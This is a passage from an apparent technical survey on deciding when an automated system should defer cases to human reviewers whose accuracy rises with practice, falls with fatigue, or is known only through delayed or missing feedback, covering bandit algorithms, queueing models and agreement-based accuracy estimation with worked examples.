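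| Change in the reviewer | What accuracy depends on | Type of arm |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on deferred cases | cases answered so far | rested and rising |
| Fatigue | cases answered since the last rest | rotting with use, recovering with rest |
| Time of day | the clock | restless, with rises and falls |
| Training elsewhere | time | restless and rising |

The best policy depends on the type of arm, even when every reviewer's accuracy curve is known in advance. With restless arms, the best policy always picks the reviewer who is currently most accurate, because today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's accuracy. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) proves that this greedy policy is also best for rested arms that rot. For rested arms that rise, the best policy uses the same arm in every round.

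The greedy policy can fail when one reviewer's accuracy depends on workload (rested) and another's depends on time (restless). Suppose 50 cases arrive in the morning and 50 in the afternoon. Reviewer A is right on 90% of the first 50 cases they answer that day and 60% of the rest. Reviewer B is right 85% of the time in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, whatever their workload. The greedy policy sends the morning's cases to A, which leaves both reviewers at 60% for the afternoon, so it gets 75 cases right on average. Using B in the morning and A in the afternoon gets 87.5 right on average. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec et al., 2020) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case. With one rested and one restless arm, any algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each arm changes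 only once.

### Policy regret

Static and dynamic regret compare a policy with alternatives on the same sequence of losses. If a system never defers to a trainee who starts at 60% accuracy, the trainee stays at 60% in that sequence. If the model is right 80% of the time, never deferring looks like the best choice in every round and both kinds of regret are zero, even though the trainee might have reached 95% with practice.

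Policy regret accounts for this by letting accuracy depend on the policy:

policy regret = E[errors of the policy used] − min over all policies of E[errors of that policy].

Each term uses the accuracy that reviewers would have had if that policy had been used from the first case. The idea comes from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), by Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari, who compared an algorithm with fixed choices. Heidari and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best policy of any kind, which is also a fixed choice for rising arms.

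Heidari and colleagues note that Exp3 has low ordinary regret but can have large policy regret on rising arms. Arora and colleagues showed that algorithms with low ordinary regret can be modified to achieve low policy regret if rewards depend only on a limited number of recent choices. The modified algorithm repeats each choice for a whole batch of rounds, so most of the batch reflects that choice's long-run effect. A reviewer's fatigue could meet the condition of limited dependence if it disappears overnight, but skill built up over a career doesn't.

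### A trainee who passes the model

Suppose a trainee's accuracy after n cases is

p(n) = 0.95 − 0.35 · exp(−n/200),

and the model is right 80% of the time. The trainee starts at 60% and reaches 80% when exp(−n/200) = 0.15/0.35, which is after about 170 cases. Up to that point, they make about 15 more errors than the model would have made. Afterwards they are more accurate, but they need a further 235 cases to make up for those 15 errors.

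| Total cases | Errors if the model answers | Errors if the trainee answers |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 34 | 49 |
| 405 | 81 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 570 |

Deferring cases to improve the reviewer's accuracy reduces total errors only if more than about 405 cases remain. In a sequence of 10,000 cases, a policy that never defers has a policy regret of 1,430 errors, although its static and dynamic regret are zero.

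The example also shows why Heidari and colleagues' best policy uses a single arm. One trainee who answers 2,000 cases makes about 170 errors, while four such trainees who answer 500 each make about 357 in total, because each goes through the same inaccurate early period. A hospital that needs several competent radiologists would still have to train them all.

### When a learning algorithm gives up

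A greedy policy stops sending cases to the trainee almost immediately, since the first few answers usually put their average below 80%. A compulsory trial helps only if it is long enough. The trainee becomes as accurate as the model at case 170, but their average over all cases so far is still 71% because it includes the early mistakes. That average reaches 80% only around case 405, by which time the trainee is right about 90% of the time.

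A fixed margin for uncertainty may not be wide enough either. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives an upper limit of the average plus 1.22/√n after n cases, at 95% confidence. With typical results, this limit falls below 80% at about case 73. A policy that stops deferring then has already incurred 10 of the 15 extra errors, without any of the later benefit. Chance can make it stop earlier or later.

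Ordinary UCB does better here because its bonus is larger and keeps growing while an arm goes unused. With a bonus of √(2 ln t/n) and average results, it starts sending most cases to the trainee after roughly 650 cases in total. UCB fails if the trainee learns slowly compared with the length of the sequence. If the 200 in the formula becomes 2,000, the trainee needs ten times as much practice. Over 10,000 cases, UCB then defers only about 420 and makes about 2,070 errors in total, compared with about 1,195 if it deferred every case.

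Metelli and colleagues built a similar test in which one of two arms becomes the better one only after the algorithm has used it for a fixed share of all rounds. When the test ended, several standard algorithms, including some with sliding windows, still had regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Algorithms for rising arms

Heidari and colleagues assume that each use of an arm shows its exact reward and that the reward curve is concave, meaning that each gain is no larger than the one before. Concavity gives a lower limit on an arm's future reward, where it stays at its current level, and an upper limit, where it keeps rising at the latest rate until it reaches the maximum. Their algorithm uses every remaining arm once per phase, recalculates both limits on each arm's total reward, and drops an arm when its upper limit falls below another arm's lower limit.

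After 100 cases, the trainee's accuracy is 73.8% and rising by about 0.11 percentage points per case. The lower limit on the trainee's future accuracy therefore stays at 73.8% for the rest of the sequence, while the upper limit rises steadily to 100% over the next 247 cases. With 10,000 cases in total, the algorithm keeps both arms until phase 172, then drops the model because the trainee's lower limit exceeds what the model can achieve.

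For n arms, the policy regret is at most n · τ, where τ is the number of phases needed to separate the best arm from the others. Heidari and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on this bound in general by more than a constant factor. Ten trainees who look identical for their first 200 cases could therefore require 2,000 trial cases in total. Heidari and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed set of concave curves, regret divided by the number of cases approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

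In practice, nobody observes a trainee's exact accuracy, only right and wrong answers. Metelli and colleagues' R-ed-UCB handles such noise for rested arms:

1. It averages an arm's latest h rewards.
2. It compares them with the h rewards before those, to estimate how fast the arm is improving.
3. It projects the improvement to the level the arm would have reached if the algorithm had used it in every round so far.
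4. It adds a margin for uncertainty and chooses the arm with the highest total.

The window h is a fixed fraction of the number of times the algorithm has used the arm. For curves that flatten quickly, such as the trainee's, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The margin is very wide because small errors in the estimated slope grow when the algorithm uses it to project far ahead. If answers are scored as right or wrong, the window covers a quarter of the arm's record, and cases are split evenly between trainee and model, the margin falls to ten percentage points only after about 1.4 million cases. The T^(2/3) rate therefore guarantees little for a single trainee.

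R-ed-UCB still performed well in experiments. It had the lowest final regret in the two-arm test. It had the second lowest of seven algorithms in a test with 15 rising arms, where rewards were less noisy than right-or-wrong answers are. In a third test, the arms were seven machine-learning algorithms that classified film reviews and learned only when the bandit chose them. R-ed-UCB beat the other methods in this test with a much shorter window, although individual learning curves were not always rising or concave.

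### Is human learning concave?

Without concavity, a trainee might make no progress for months and then suddenly improve. A system that stops sending the trainee cases may miss the improvement, but the improvement may also never come. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every policy has regret of at least γT/12, where γ is the largest possible jump from one use to the next and T is the number of cases. For a jump of 35 points and 10,000 cases, that is about 290 errors. The bound holds even when the algorithm sees exact rewards.

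*Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) proves that even some concave arms force regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is compatible with the result of Heidari and colleagues, who fix the curves first and then lengthen the sequence. In the worst case, the curve can instead stretch along with the sequence, so the reviewer's learning always takes up the same share of the rounds, as with the slow trainee.

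Other researchers therefore measure what fraction of the best policy's reward an algorithm can guarantee. With k rising arms, algorithms that make no random choices can guarantee a fraction of order 1/k, according to *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025). Blum and Ravichandran show in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* that random choices can raise this to about 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor, but no higher. These guarantees add little when a good model is available, because always using a model that is right 80% of the time already earns at least 80% of the best policy's reward.

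A method in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses concavity to bound an arm's final reward from a shorter trial. If an arm's reward is r after T/(2k) uses, its reward after T uses lies between r and 2k · r, ignoring measurement error. With two arms (k = 2) and a trainee who has reached 70% accuracy, the bounds are 70% and 280%, so the upper bound is useless because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Both this work and the 2025 paper tune their algorithms' settings on sample problems. In principle, a hospital could do the same with the records of earlier trainees.

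Heidari and colleagues call concavity "very natural and common" in human learning and cite laboratory studies. But a smooth average doesn't show that each person improves smoothly. Suppose every trainee starts at 60% accuracy and has a 1 in 200 chance on each case of jumping to 95% and staying there. No individual's curve is concave unless the jump comes at the start, yet the average over many trainees is the curve p(n) above. To check the assumption, an operator would need long records of individual trainees.

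### Reviewers who tire and recover

Rotting arms are much easier to handle. *Rotting Bandits* (2017), by Levine and colleagues, gives the example of online workers who grow bored with transcribing licence plates. If a worker's accuracy can only fall, a system that stops using them won't miss a later improvement, so incomplete learning is much less of a danger.

Heidari and colleagues' algorithm for this case tries every arm once, then always uses the one whose latest reward was highest. When rewards are exact, it wastes at most one use per arm, so its policy regret is at most the number of arms, regardless of the sequence's length. With noisy rewards, a single wrong answer could make a good worker look bad. FEWA, from Seznec and colleagues' *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones*, therefore compares averages over longer and longer windows and drops arms whose averages are clearly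 lower. Its regret is of order √(K · T) for K arms and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even for arms that never change.

These results don't apply to a tired reviewer who can recover. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of the first 50 cases after a rest and 70% of later ones, and a rest lasts as long as the model takes to receive 50 cases. If the model is right 80% of the time, 1,000 cases lead to the following expected errors:

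| Policy | Errors |
|---|---|
| Always defer | 290 |
| Always keep | 200 |
| Alternate 50 deferred and 50 kept cases | 150 |

A system that stops deferring after the first fall in accuracy makes about 195 errors, because it misses every later recovery.

Recovering bandits, also called recharging bandits, describe arms of this kind. Seznec and colleagues cite Immorlica and Kleinberg (2018), Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019), and a model of boredom in recommender systems by Warlop and colleagues. In the boredom model, rewards fall while the system repeats an action and can rise again after a long enough pause. Warlop and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which plans for the later effects of current choices.

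### Reviewers who learn only when the system picks them

A person can learn the wrong habit from practice, or miss the feedback that would correct it. The rising-bandit model does not cover these cases, because in it practice always helps. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) studies a system that chooses among several learning experts. In each round, only the chosen expert receives feedback and learns from it. The system aims to do nearly as well as if it had used the best expert from the start.

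They prove that no system can guarantee this without some coordination with the experts. The counterexample needs only one learner and one fixed alternative, much like a reviewer and a model. The learner chooses between two actions using Hedge, a standard algorithm that favours actions with lower past losses. The losses follow one of three sequences, chosen at random. In one of them, the system leaves the learner out of about a twelfth of all rounds, between a quarter and halfway through the sequence. Because it misses the feedback from those rounds, the learner recommends the worse action in the last twelfth of the sequence. The system's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the system knows how the learner works and sees the losses of every action.

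The 2018 version, *Learning to Interact with Learning Agents* by Singla and colleagues, restores a guarantee by letting the system withhold feedback. Its algorithm, LIL, picks experts much as Exp3 does. It then shows the chosen expert the result with probability η/(N · p), where N is the number of experts, p is the probability of picking that expert, and η is a parameter. Each expert therefore learns in a fraction η/N of all rounds, spread evenly over time. With two experts and η = 10%, an expert picked 90% of the time sees the result in about one in 18 of the rounds they are picked for, and an expert picked 10% of the time sees it in half of theirs, so both learn from 5% of all rounds.

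If an expert who always receives feedback has regret of order T^β, the regret of LIL is at most of order T^(1/(2−β)). For Hedge, β is ½, so the bound is of order T^(2/3). In a simulation based on the counterexample, regret grew in proportion to T for Exp3 and roughly as T^0.62 for LIL. When losses were random draws from fixed distributions, Exp3 did better, because withholding feedback only slowed the learning.

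Withholding feedback works better for software than for people. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 6%, ignoring constants, so each expert would learn from fewer than 300 rounds. A radiologist who reads most of the scans would almost never find out whether their readings were right. The system also can't stop people from learning in other ways, such as by noticing patterns in the cases. The impossibility result still matters for deferral, because it shows that giving a reviewer too few cases early on can cause errors much later.

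### Planning around fatigue

If a reviewer tires with every case, the usual rule of deferring whenever the reviewer is currently more accurate than the model can use up their most accurate reviews on easy cases. Suppose a session has 40 hard cases, on which the model is right 60% of the time, and 60 easy ones, on which it is right 85% of the time, in random order. The reviewer is right on 90% of the first 40 cases they receive and 70% of any later ones, hard or easy. The usual rule defers the first 40 cases, most of them easy, and then defers the remaining hard ones to a tired reviewer. It makes about 16.6 errors on average, compared with 13 for a system that defers only the hard cases.

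Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system called FALCON to plan in this way. They describe deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with limits on cumulative quantities. The state consists of the current case and the workload ρ, the number of cases the reviewer has answered in the session. Each deferral adds 1 to ρ, which otherwise stays the same.

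The simulated reviewer warms up briefly, then follows an S-shaped decline:

accuracy = base + (peak − base)/(1 + exp[k(ρ − m)]),

where m is the workload at the middle of the decline and k sets its steepness. In one of their examples, scaled to a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 100% over the first five cases. It is down to 85% after 37 or 38 and about 73% after 60. The warm-up accelerates until the peak, so the curve isn't concave even before fatigue sets in.

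FALCON learns its policy by reinforcement learning on simulated sessions with randomly drawn fatigue curves. Training also keeps coverage near a target. To get about 40% coverage, Zhang and colleagues require the share of deferred cases to stay between 55% and 65%. One penalty grows if the system defers too much, and another if it defers too little. The lower limit prevents the trained policy from abandoning the reviewer altogether, but it applies to the average workload and doesn't ensure that the system tests the reviewer on every kind of case.

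Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that treat reviewers' accuracy as constant. They averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage, from 0% to 100%. On four image datasets, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best of the other methods. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, for fatigue patterns that none of the systems had specifically trained on.

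| Reviewer's fatigue | FALCON | Best method that assumes constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue, from above 90% to below 50% in 80 steps | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained every method on the specific pattern, their method's advantage was 0.8 points for the steady reviewer and 5.0 for the one who tired rapidly. This supports their claim that planning for fatigue causes the gain. They also gave one of the other methods a memory of the session without training it to plan ahead. That method improved when the system deferred few cases and got worse when the system deferred many.

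The simulated fatigue is much steeper than anything measured in large screening programmes, so the gains in a hospital would probably be smaller. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a fatigue curve from a 1997 mammogram study, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the reviewer was still simulated, and the images showed colon tissue instead of breast tissue.

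The simulated reviewer is simple in other ways too. The chance of an error depends on workload and not on how hard the case is, every case is equally tiring, and the reviewer recovers only between sessions. Once trained, FALCON uses the images and the number of cases already deferred, but gets no feedback on whether the reviewer's answers are right. It can therefore adjust for ordinary fatigue before any errors appear, but it treats a reviewer who slept badly and starts the day at 70% accuracy like any other fresh reviewer.

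### Learning over months and tiring within a day

A real trainee improves over months and tires every afternoon. Suppose the trainee with curve p(n) answers 100 cases on the first day, and fatigue lowers their accuracy by ten percentage points after the 50th. They are right on about 64% of the first 50 cases and 61% of the rest, even though their underlying skill rises from 60% to 74% over the day. The next morning, they start at 74%. A system that compared only the two halves of the first day would estimate that the trainee was getting worse.

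None of these models can represent both lasting learning and fatigue within a day. R-ed-UCB counts all the cases a reviewer has ever answered, so a drop in accuracy from afternoon fatigue would lower its estimate of how fast the reviewer learns. FALCON counts only the cases in the current session, so it would predict a beginner's accuracy every morning. Both models also keep skill constant while a reviewer gets no cases, although people can lose skills they don't practise.

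Heidari and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can achieve low policy regret on arms that improve at first and later decline, and noted that simply combining their two methods doesn't work. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021), by Lindner, Heidari and Krause, analyses an algorithm for arms whose rewards either keep rising or eventually fall. Such an arm could describe a worker who learns a task and then grows bored with it, but it doesn't capture accuracy that recovers every night.

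A planning system could keep two counts of the cases a reviewer has handled, one over their whole career and one since their last rest. Each deferral would then make the reviewer more accurate next month but less accurate this afternoon. To weigh these effects, the system would need a curve showing how accuracy changes with each count. FALCON relies on simulated curves that its designers supply, while the rising-bandit algorithms learn a curve from the reviewer's own answers, but slowly and for only one count.

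## What if the correct answer arrives late?

Most of the methods described so far receive feedback on each answer before the next case arrives. In many deployments, feedback takes much longer. A biopsy may show fairly soon whether a radiologist was right to send a woman for further tests after a mammogram, but a missed cancer may be found only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. A cardholder's dispute alerts a bank to a fraudulent payment it let through, and an author's appeal alerts a platform to a post that a moderator wrongly removed. Until the feedback arrives, the system has to keep deciding which cases to defer, based on evidence of how accurate the reviewer used to be.

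### Kinds of delay

| What sets the delay | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is fixed | tomorrow's temperature | the evidence is always a day old |
| Chance | a biopsy result that takes a varying number of days | outcomes arrive out of order |
| A cut-off (censoring) | a payment that nobody has disputed so far | an unreported error looks like a correct answer |
| Whether the answer was right | errors that surface sooner than correct answers | the recent record is biased |
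| The deferral policy | a post waiting in a review queue | each deferral holds up later ones |

Delays that depend on the answer can look like drift. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, errors surface after 100 cases, and the system can confirm a correct answer only after 500. After 1,000 cases, the system has recorded 90 errors and 450 correct answers, so the reviewer appears to be right 83% of the time. To avoid this bias, the system should leave out the latest 500 cases, which makes the estimate less current.

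### Paying once or at every change

If accuracy is stable, a delay adds few errors. Suppose the model is ten points more accurate than the reviewer and outcomes arrive 500 cases late. The system may defer the first 500 cases before it learns anything, which adds 50 errors. After that, one outcome arrives per case and the system learns as fast as it would have without the delay. The total added by the delay stays at about 50 errors whether the system handles 10,000 cases or a million.

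*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves a general version of this. When outcomes are random draws from fixed distributions, delay adds to the regret by an amount at most proportional to the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) likewise describes a regret term that depends on the number of missing observations and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Random delays make little difference. If they are independent and average 500 cases, Joulani and colleagues' bound on the expected maximum number of outstanding outcomes is about 655 in 10,000 cases.

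If rewards can change arbitrarily, delay multiplies the regret bound instead. Joulani and colleagues propose running several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for its outcome, while other copies handle the cases in between. With a delay of 500, each of the 501 copies decides only about 20 of 10,000 cases. A regret bound of √T becomes √(501 · T), which is about 22 times as large. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this bound was the best possible for bandits. The bound is also on static regret, so it doesn't guarantee that the system adapts when a reviewer's accuracy changes.

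A system that does track the reviewer's accuracy makes extra errors at every change because of the delay. In the running example, the reviewer falls ten points below the model at case 1,001. With outcomes arriving 500 cases late, the system keeps deferring for an extra 500 cases, which adds 50 errors. When the reviewer recovers at case 2,001, even a system that audited every kept case would detect the recovery 500 cases later than it would without the delay, which adds another 50 errors.

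If the reviewer's accuracy changes as fast as outcomes arrive, using those outcomes to decide when to defer can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose the reviewer's accuracy alternates between 90% and 70% every 500 cases, the model is right 80% of the time, and the system always chooses whichever was better 500 cases ago. The system then defers when the reviewer is 70% accurate and uses the model when the reviewer is 90% accurate. Its error rate is 25%, compared with 20% for always or never deferring and 15% for perfect switching.

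Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general if it learns only from delayed outcomes. With K arms, Γ changes and a delay of D rounds, the worst-case dynamic regret is at least of order

√(K · (Γ + 1) · T) + (Γ + 1) · D,

up to a maximum of T. If accuracy changes every D rounds, the second term is about T, and the system can't learn anything useful.

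A system that waits for screening outcomes cannot detect drift within a working day as it happens. In the English trial described earlier, readers' recall rate fell within a single session, but the outcome of a cleared mammogram may not be known for years. The system can still use old outcomes to learn a pattern that recurs with the hour or the number of cases read, and the delay then matters only while it is first learning that pattern. To detect an irregular change, such as one caused by a bad night's sleep, the system needs evidence that arrives sooner.

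### Early signals

Vernade and colleagues study a system that receives a signal immediately and the outcome later. In their example, an online service recommends books. It sees at once whether a user downloads a book, but only later whether the user reads it. A book's popularity may change from week to week, while the chance that someone reads a book they have downloaded stays the same. If p(s) is the current probability of signal s after some action, and θ(s) is the fixed average outcome after that signal, the expected outcome is

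Σ p(s) · θ(s).

Their algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the two parts from different data:

1. It estimates p(s) for each action from signals in a recent window, which involves no delay.
2. It estimates θ(s) from every outcome that has arrived so far, however old, because θ doesn't change.
3. It combines optimistic versions of both estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

With S possible signals, a delay of D adds a term of order S · D to the regret bound, regardless of how many changes occur. For two signals, a delay of 500 and 20 changes, this term is about 1,000. For algorithms that ignore the signals, it is 10,500, which is more than the total number of cases in the running example. If there are fewer changes than possible signals, the early signals may not be worth using.

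In simulations of 8,000 rounds with four arms and a change every 2,000 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant did better than ordinary UCB and sliding-window UCB at delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. When delays were long, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds even for a version of UCB that was given the time of each change.

In breast screening, a second reader's verdict could serve as the early signal. The hospital learns within days whether the two readers agree, and later compares both verdicts with the final outcome. Unlike a download, which is a step through which the recommendation has its effect, the second reader's verdict only checks the first reader's answer. How strongly agreement suggests that the first reader is right depends on the first reader's accuracy, so θ changes with the accuracy the system is trying to track.

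The resulting bias can be large. Suppose both readers are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. They agree on 82% of cases. The first reader is right on 98.8% of the cases where they agree and 50% of those where they disagree, and the system learns these two figures from past outcomes. Then the first reader's accuracy falls to 70%. Agreement drops to 66%, and the system calculates

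0.66 × 0.988 + 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.82.

The system's estimate of the reader's accuracy has fallen, but only to 82%, when the true figure is 70%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the system would keep deferring to the reader. The delayed outcomes would correct θ over time, but an average over the whole record would change slowly.

Vernade and colleagues tested a different violation of their assumption. In some rounds, the signal was pure noise and the reward depended directly on the action. In a stable problem without delay, NSD-UCRL2 did at least as well as UCB when 10% of rounds were noisy. At 30%, it failed if the noisy rounds changed which arm was best. When the problem changed over time and the delay was 500 rounds, it still learned faster than UCB and sliding-window UCB if few rounds were noisy, but at 50% none of the three could solve the problem.

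Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) show in *Delayed Bandits* that signals can improve the regret rate only if their link to the outcome is stable. With K arms, a delay of D and T cases, regret is of order √((K + D) · T) if the link can change arbitrarily, the same as without signals. If the link is random but fixed, the number of signals replaces D whenever it is smaller. For two arms, two signals, a delay of 500 and 10,000 cases, the rates are about 2,240 with a changing link and 200 with a fixed one, before constants and logarithms.

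### When deferral creates the delay

In content moderation, the deferral policy can itself cause the delay, whereas it has no effect on how long a biopsy or a dispute takes. Each post that a platform sends to its moderators for labeling lengthens the queue, so later posts wait longer for their labels. Lykouris and Weng design an algorithm for this situation.

In their model, the system immediately keeps or removes each new post, and its decision stands until a moderator corrects it. A wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's lifetime, meaning the time during which people would view it. Let r be the expected harm per period when the system makes the better of its two choices, and ℓ the lifetime. A post that nobody reviews then causes an expected loss of r · ℓ. The algorithm, BACID, takes three decisions in each period:

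1. It removes the new post if posts of its type are harmful on average, and otherwise leaves it up.
2. It sends the post for review if β · r · ℓ is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
3. It gives the moderators the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

The factor β is 1/√(K · ℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ here is the longest lifetime. For two types with lifetimes of 500 periods, β is about 0.032. If r is 0.3 for one type, the system sends a post of that type for review when at most four others are waiting. If r is 0.05 for the other type, it sends one only when none are waiting. The rule also limits how late the labels can be, because the queue never holds more than five posts of the first type.

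Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with a benchmark that knows the expected harms and has the same review capacity, but loses nothing while posts wait. If K and the period over which the benchmark can shift capacity are fixed, BACID's average regret per period grows at most in proportion to √ℓ. No deterministic policy that uses the same rule in every period can achieve slower growth. Regret can be proportional to ℓ if a policy reviews nothing, because every uncertain post keeps its first decision, or if it sends everything for review, because the queue grows until most posts reach the end of their lifetime before they are reviewed.

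In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of moderators alternated between nine and two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while a policy that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue did much worse.

If the system doesn't know how harmful each type is, it has to learn from the moderators' labels, and the queue can then cause incomplete learning. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts, half of which are harmful, and short-lived videos, 95% of which are harmful. An optimistic version of BACID sends both types for review, but the queue of text posts is always longer, so the moderators never reach the videos. The system gets no labels for videos and therefore leaves all of them up.

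The remedy is a second queue that holds one post at a time. The system puts a post there if its data don't yet show whether posts of that type are harmful on average, and the moderators review it before anything else. In a simulation of a similar example, this version learned early that videos were harmful, while the optimistic version never got a label for any video. The second queue works like an audit of the posts rather than of the moderators.

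### A threshold that depends on the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a language model whose answers come with a confidence level. The system doesn't know how accurate the model is at each level, and can learn this only after human experts answer the deferred questions. It incurs a fee for each deferral, a holding cost for each round a question waits, and a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts.

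If the system knew the model's accuracy h at each level, the best rule would be to defer when

h < 1 − M(b)/e,

where e is the penalty for an error and b is the number of questions already waiting. M(b) is the full cost of one more deferral, which is the fee plus the expected increase in all later costs from lengthening the queue. M also depends on how many rounds remain.

The experiments use an error penalty of 1, a fee of 0.25 and a holding cost of 0.03. The experts finish a waiting question in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a run, the formulas give these thresholds:

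| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

Without a queue, the threshold would be 75%. A system with a fixed consultation cost would still use 75% when the experts are busy, so it would defer too often.

The learning algorithm, KL-PBD, applies this rule to a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy. With no labels, the bound is zero, so the system tends to defer, which lets it collect labels. In a run of 100,000 questions, the bound is still only about 68% after 100 labels, even if 90 of them show that the model was right. Using a lower bound guards against incomplete learning, which an algorithm that used the plain average would risk if the model happened to do well on the first few labelled questions.

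For K confidence levels, the regret of KL-PBD is at most of order √(K · T), up to logarithmic factors. If the model's accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only as K · log T. Both rates are the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors in the first. Regret is measured against a benchmark that is given the model's accuracy but has the same queue, so it includes only the loss from having to learn that accuracy.

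The experiments used two versions of the Qwen language model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was its confidence score. On the medical questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A system that treated the confidence score as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the same system did about as well as the standard KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset. The experiments used answer keys in place of human experts, so they don't show how people perform with a growing backlog.

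### If the reviewers in the queue also drift

Both queueing models learn about the cases or the model and assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability p, deferring also carries an expected penalty of (1 − p) · e, and the rule becomes

h < p − M(b)/e.

At 70% accuracy, the highest threshold in the table falls from 69% to 39%.

When deciding whether to defer a case, the system needs to predict how accurate the reviewer will be when they reach it. If a hospital defers a scan at 11 a.m. and the radiologist reads it at 5 p.m., the system needs to predict the radiologist's accuracy at 5 p.m. A longer queue makes that prediction harder.

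A less accurate reviewer also supplies more wrong labels. Suppose the model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 74% of questions, so a system that assumes the reviewer is always right will estimate the model's accuracy at 74%. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 70%, that estimate falls to 62%. The system may then defer more questions, even though the model is now more accurate than the reviewer. The extra questions lengthen the queue, and if the workload tired the reviewer, their accuracy falls further.

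## Can accuracy be tracked when no correct answer is available?

Sometimes no later event reveals the correct answer, such as whether a post was hateful or whether a web page was relevant to a search. The system can still compare reviewers with one another. If a reviewer who used to agree with colleagues on most cases starts to disagree with all of them, that reviewer has probably become less accurate. Statistical methods can estimate accuracy from agreement, but the basic ones work only if reviewers make their mistakes independently.

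### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two reviewers answer the same yes-or-no cases, make independent errors, and are each as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of cases on which they agree is therefore p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

One pair of reviewers isn't enough to find both accuracies. If they agree on 74% of cases, they could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or both about 85%. Three reviewers give three equations for three unknowns. Write C₁₂ for 2 × agreement − 1 between reviewers 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

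2p₁ − 1 = √(C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃).

Suppose the three reviewers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the first then falls to 70%.

| Pair | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 58% |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 62% |

Before the fall, the three values of C are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 for the first reviewer, which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the second and third reviewers. After the fall, the values are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.24, which gives the first reviewer an accuracy of 70%. The second and third reviewers agree as often as before, so the change must be in the first reviewer's accuracy.

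Agreement can't distinguish reviewers who are usually right from reviewers who are wrong just as often. Three reviewers who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same "before" column. The calculation therefore assumes that reviewers do better than chance.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The formula fails if reviewers are better at one answer than the other. In breast screening, two readers who cleared every woman would agree on every case, so the formula would rate them as perfect although they missed every cancer. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene's model of 1979 avoids this by giving each reviewer a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the reviewer is to give each answer for each correct answer. It also allows more than two labels, and different cases can have different reviewers. The estimation goes back and forth between the unknown answers and the unknown accuracies:

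1. Start with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each reviewer's confusion matrix and the frequency of each correct answer from these guesses.
3. For each case, multiply the frequency of each possible correct answer by the probability that the reviewers would then have answered as they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Use these probabilities as the new guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

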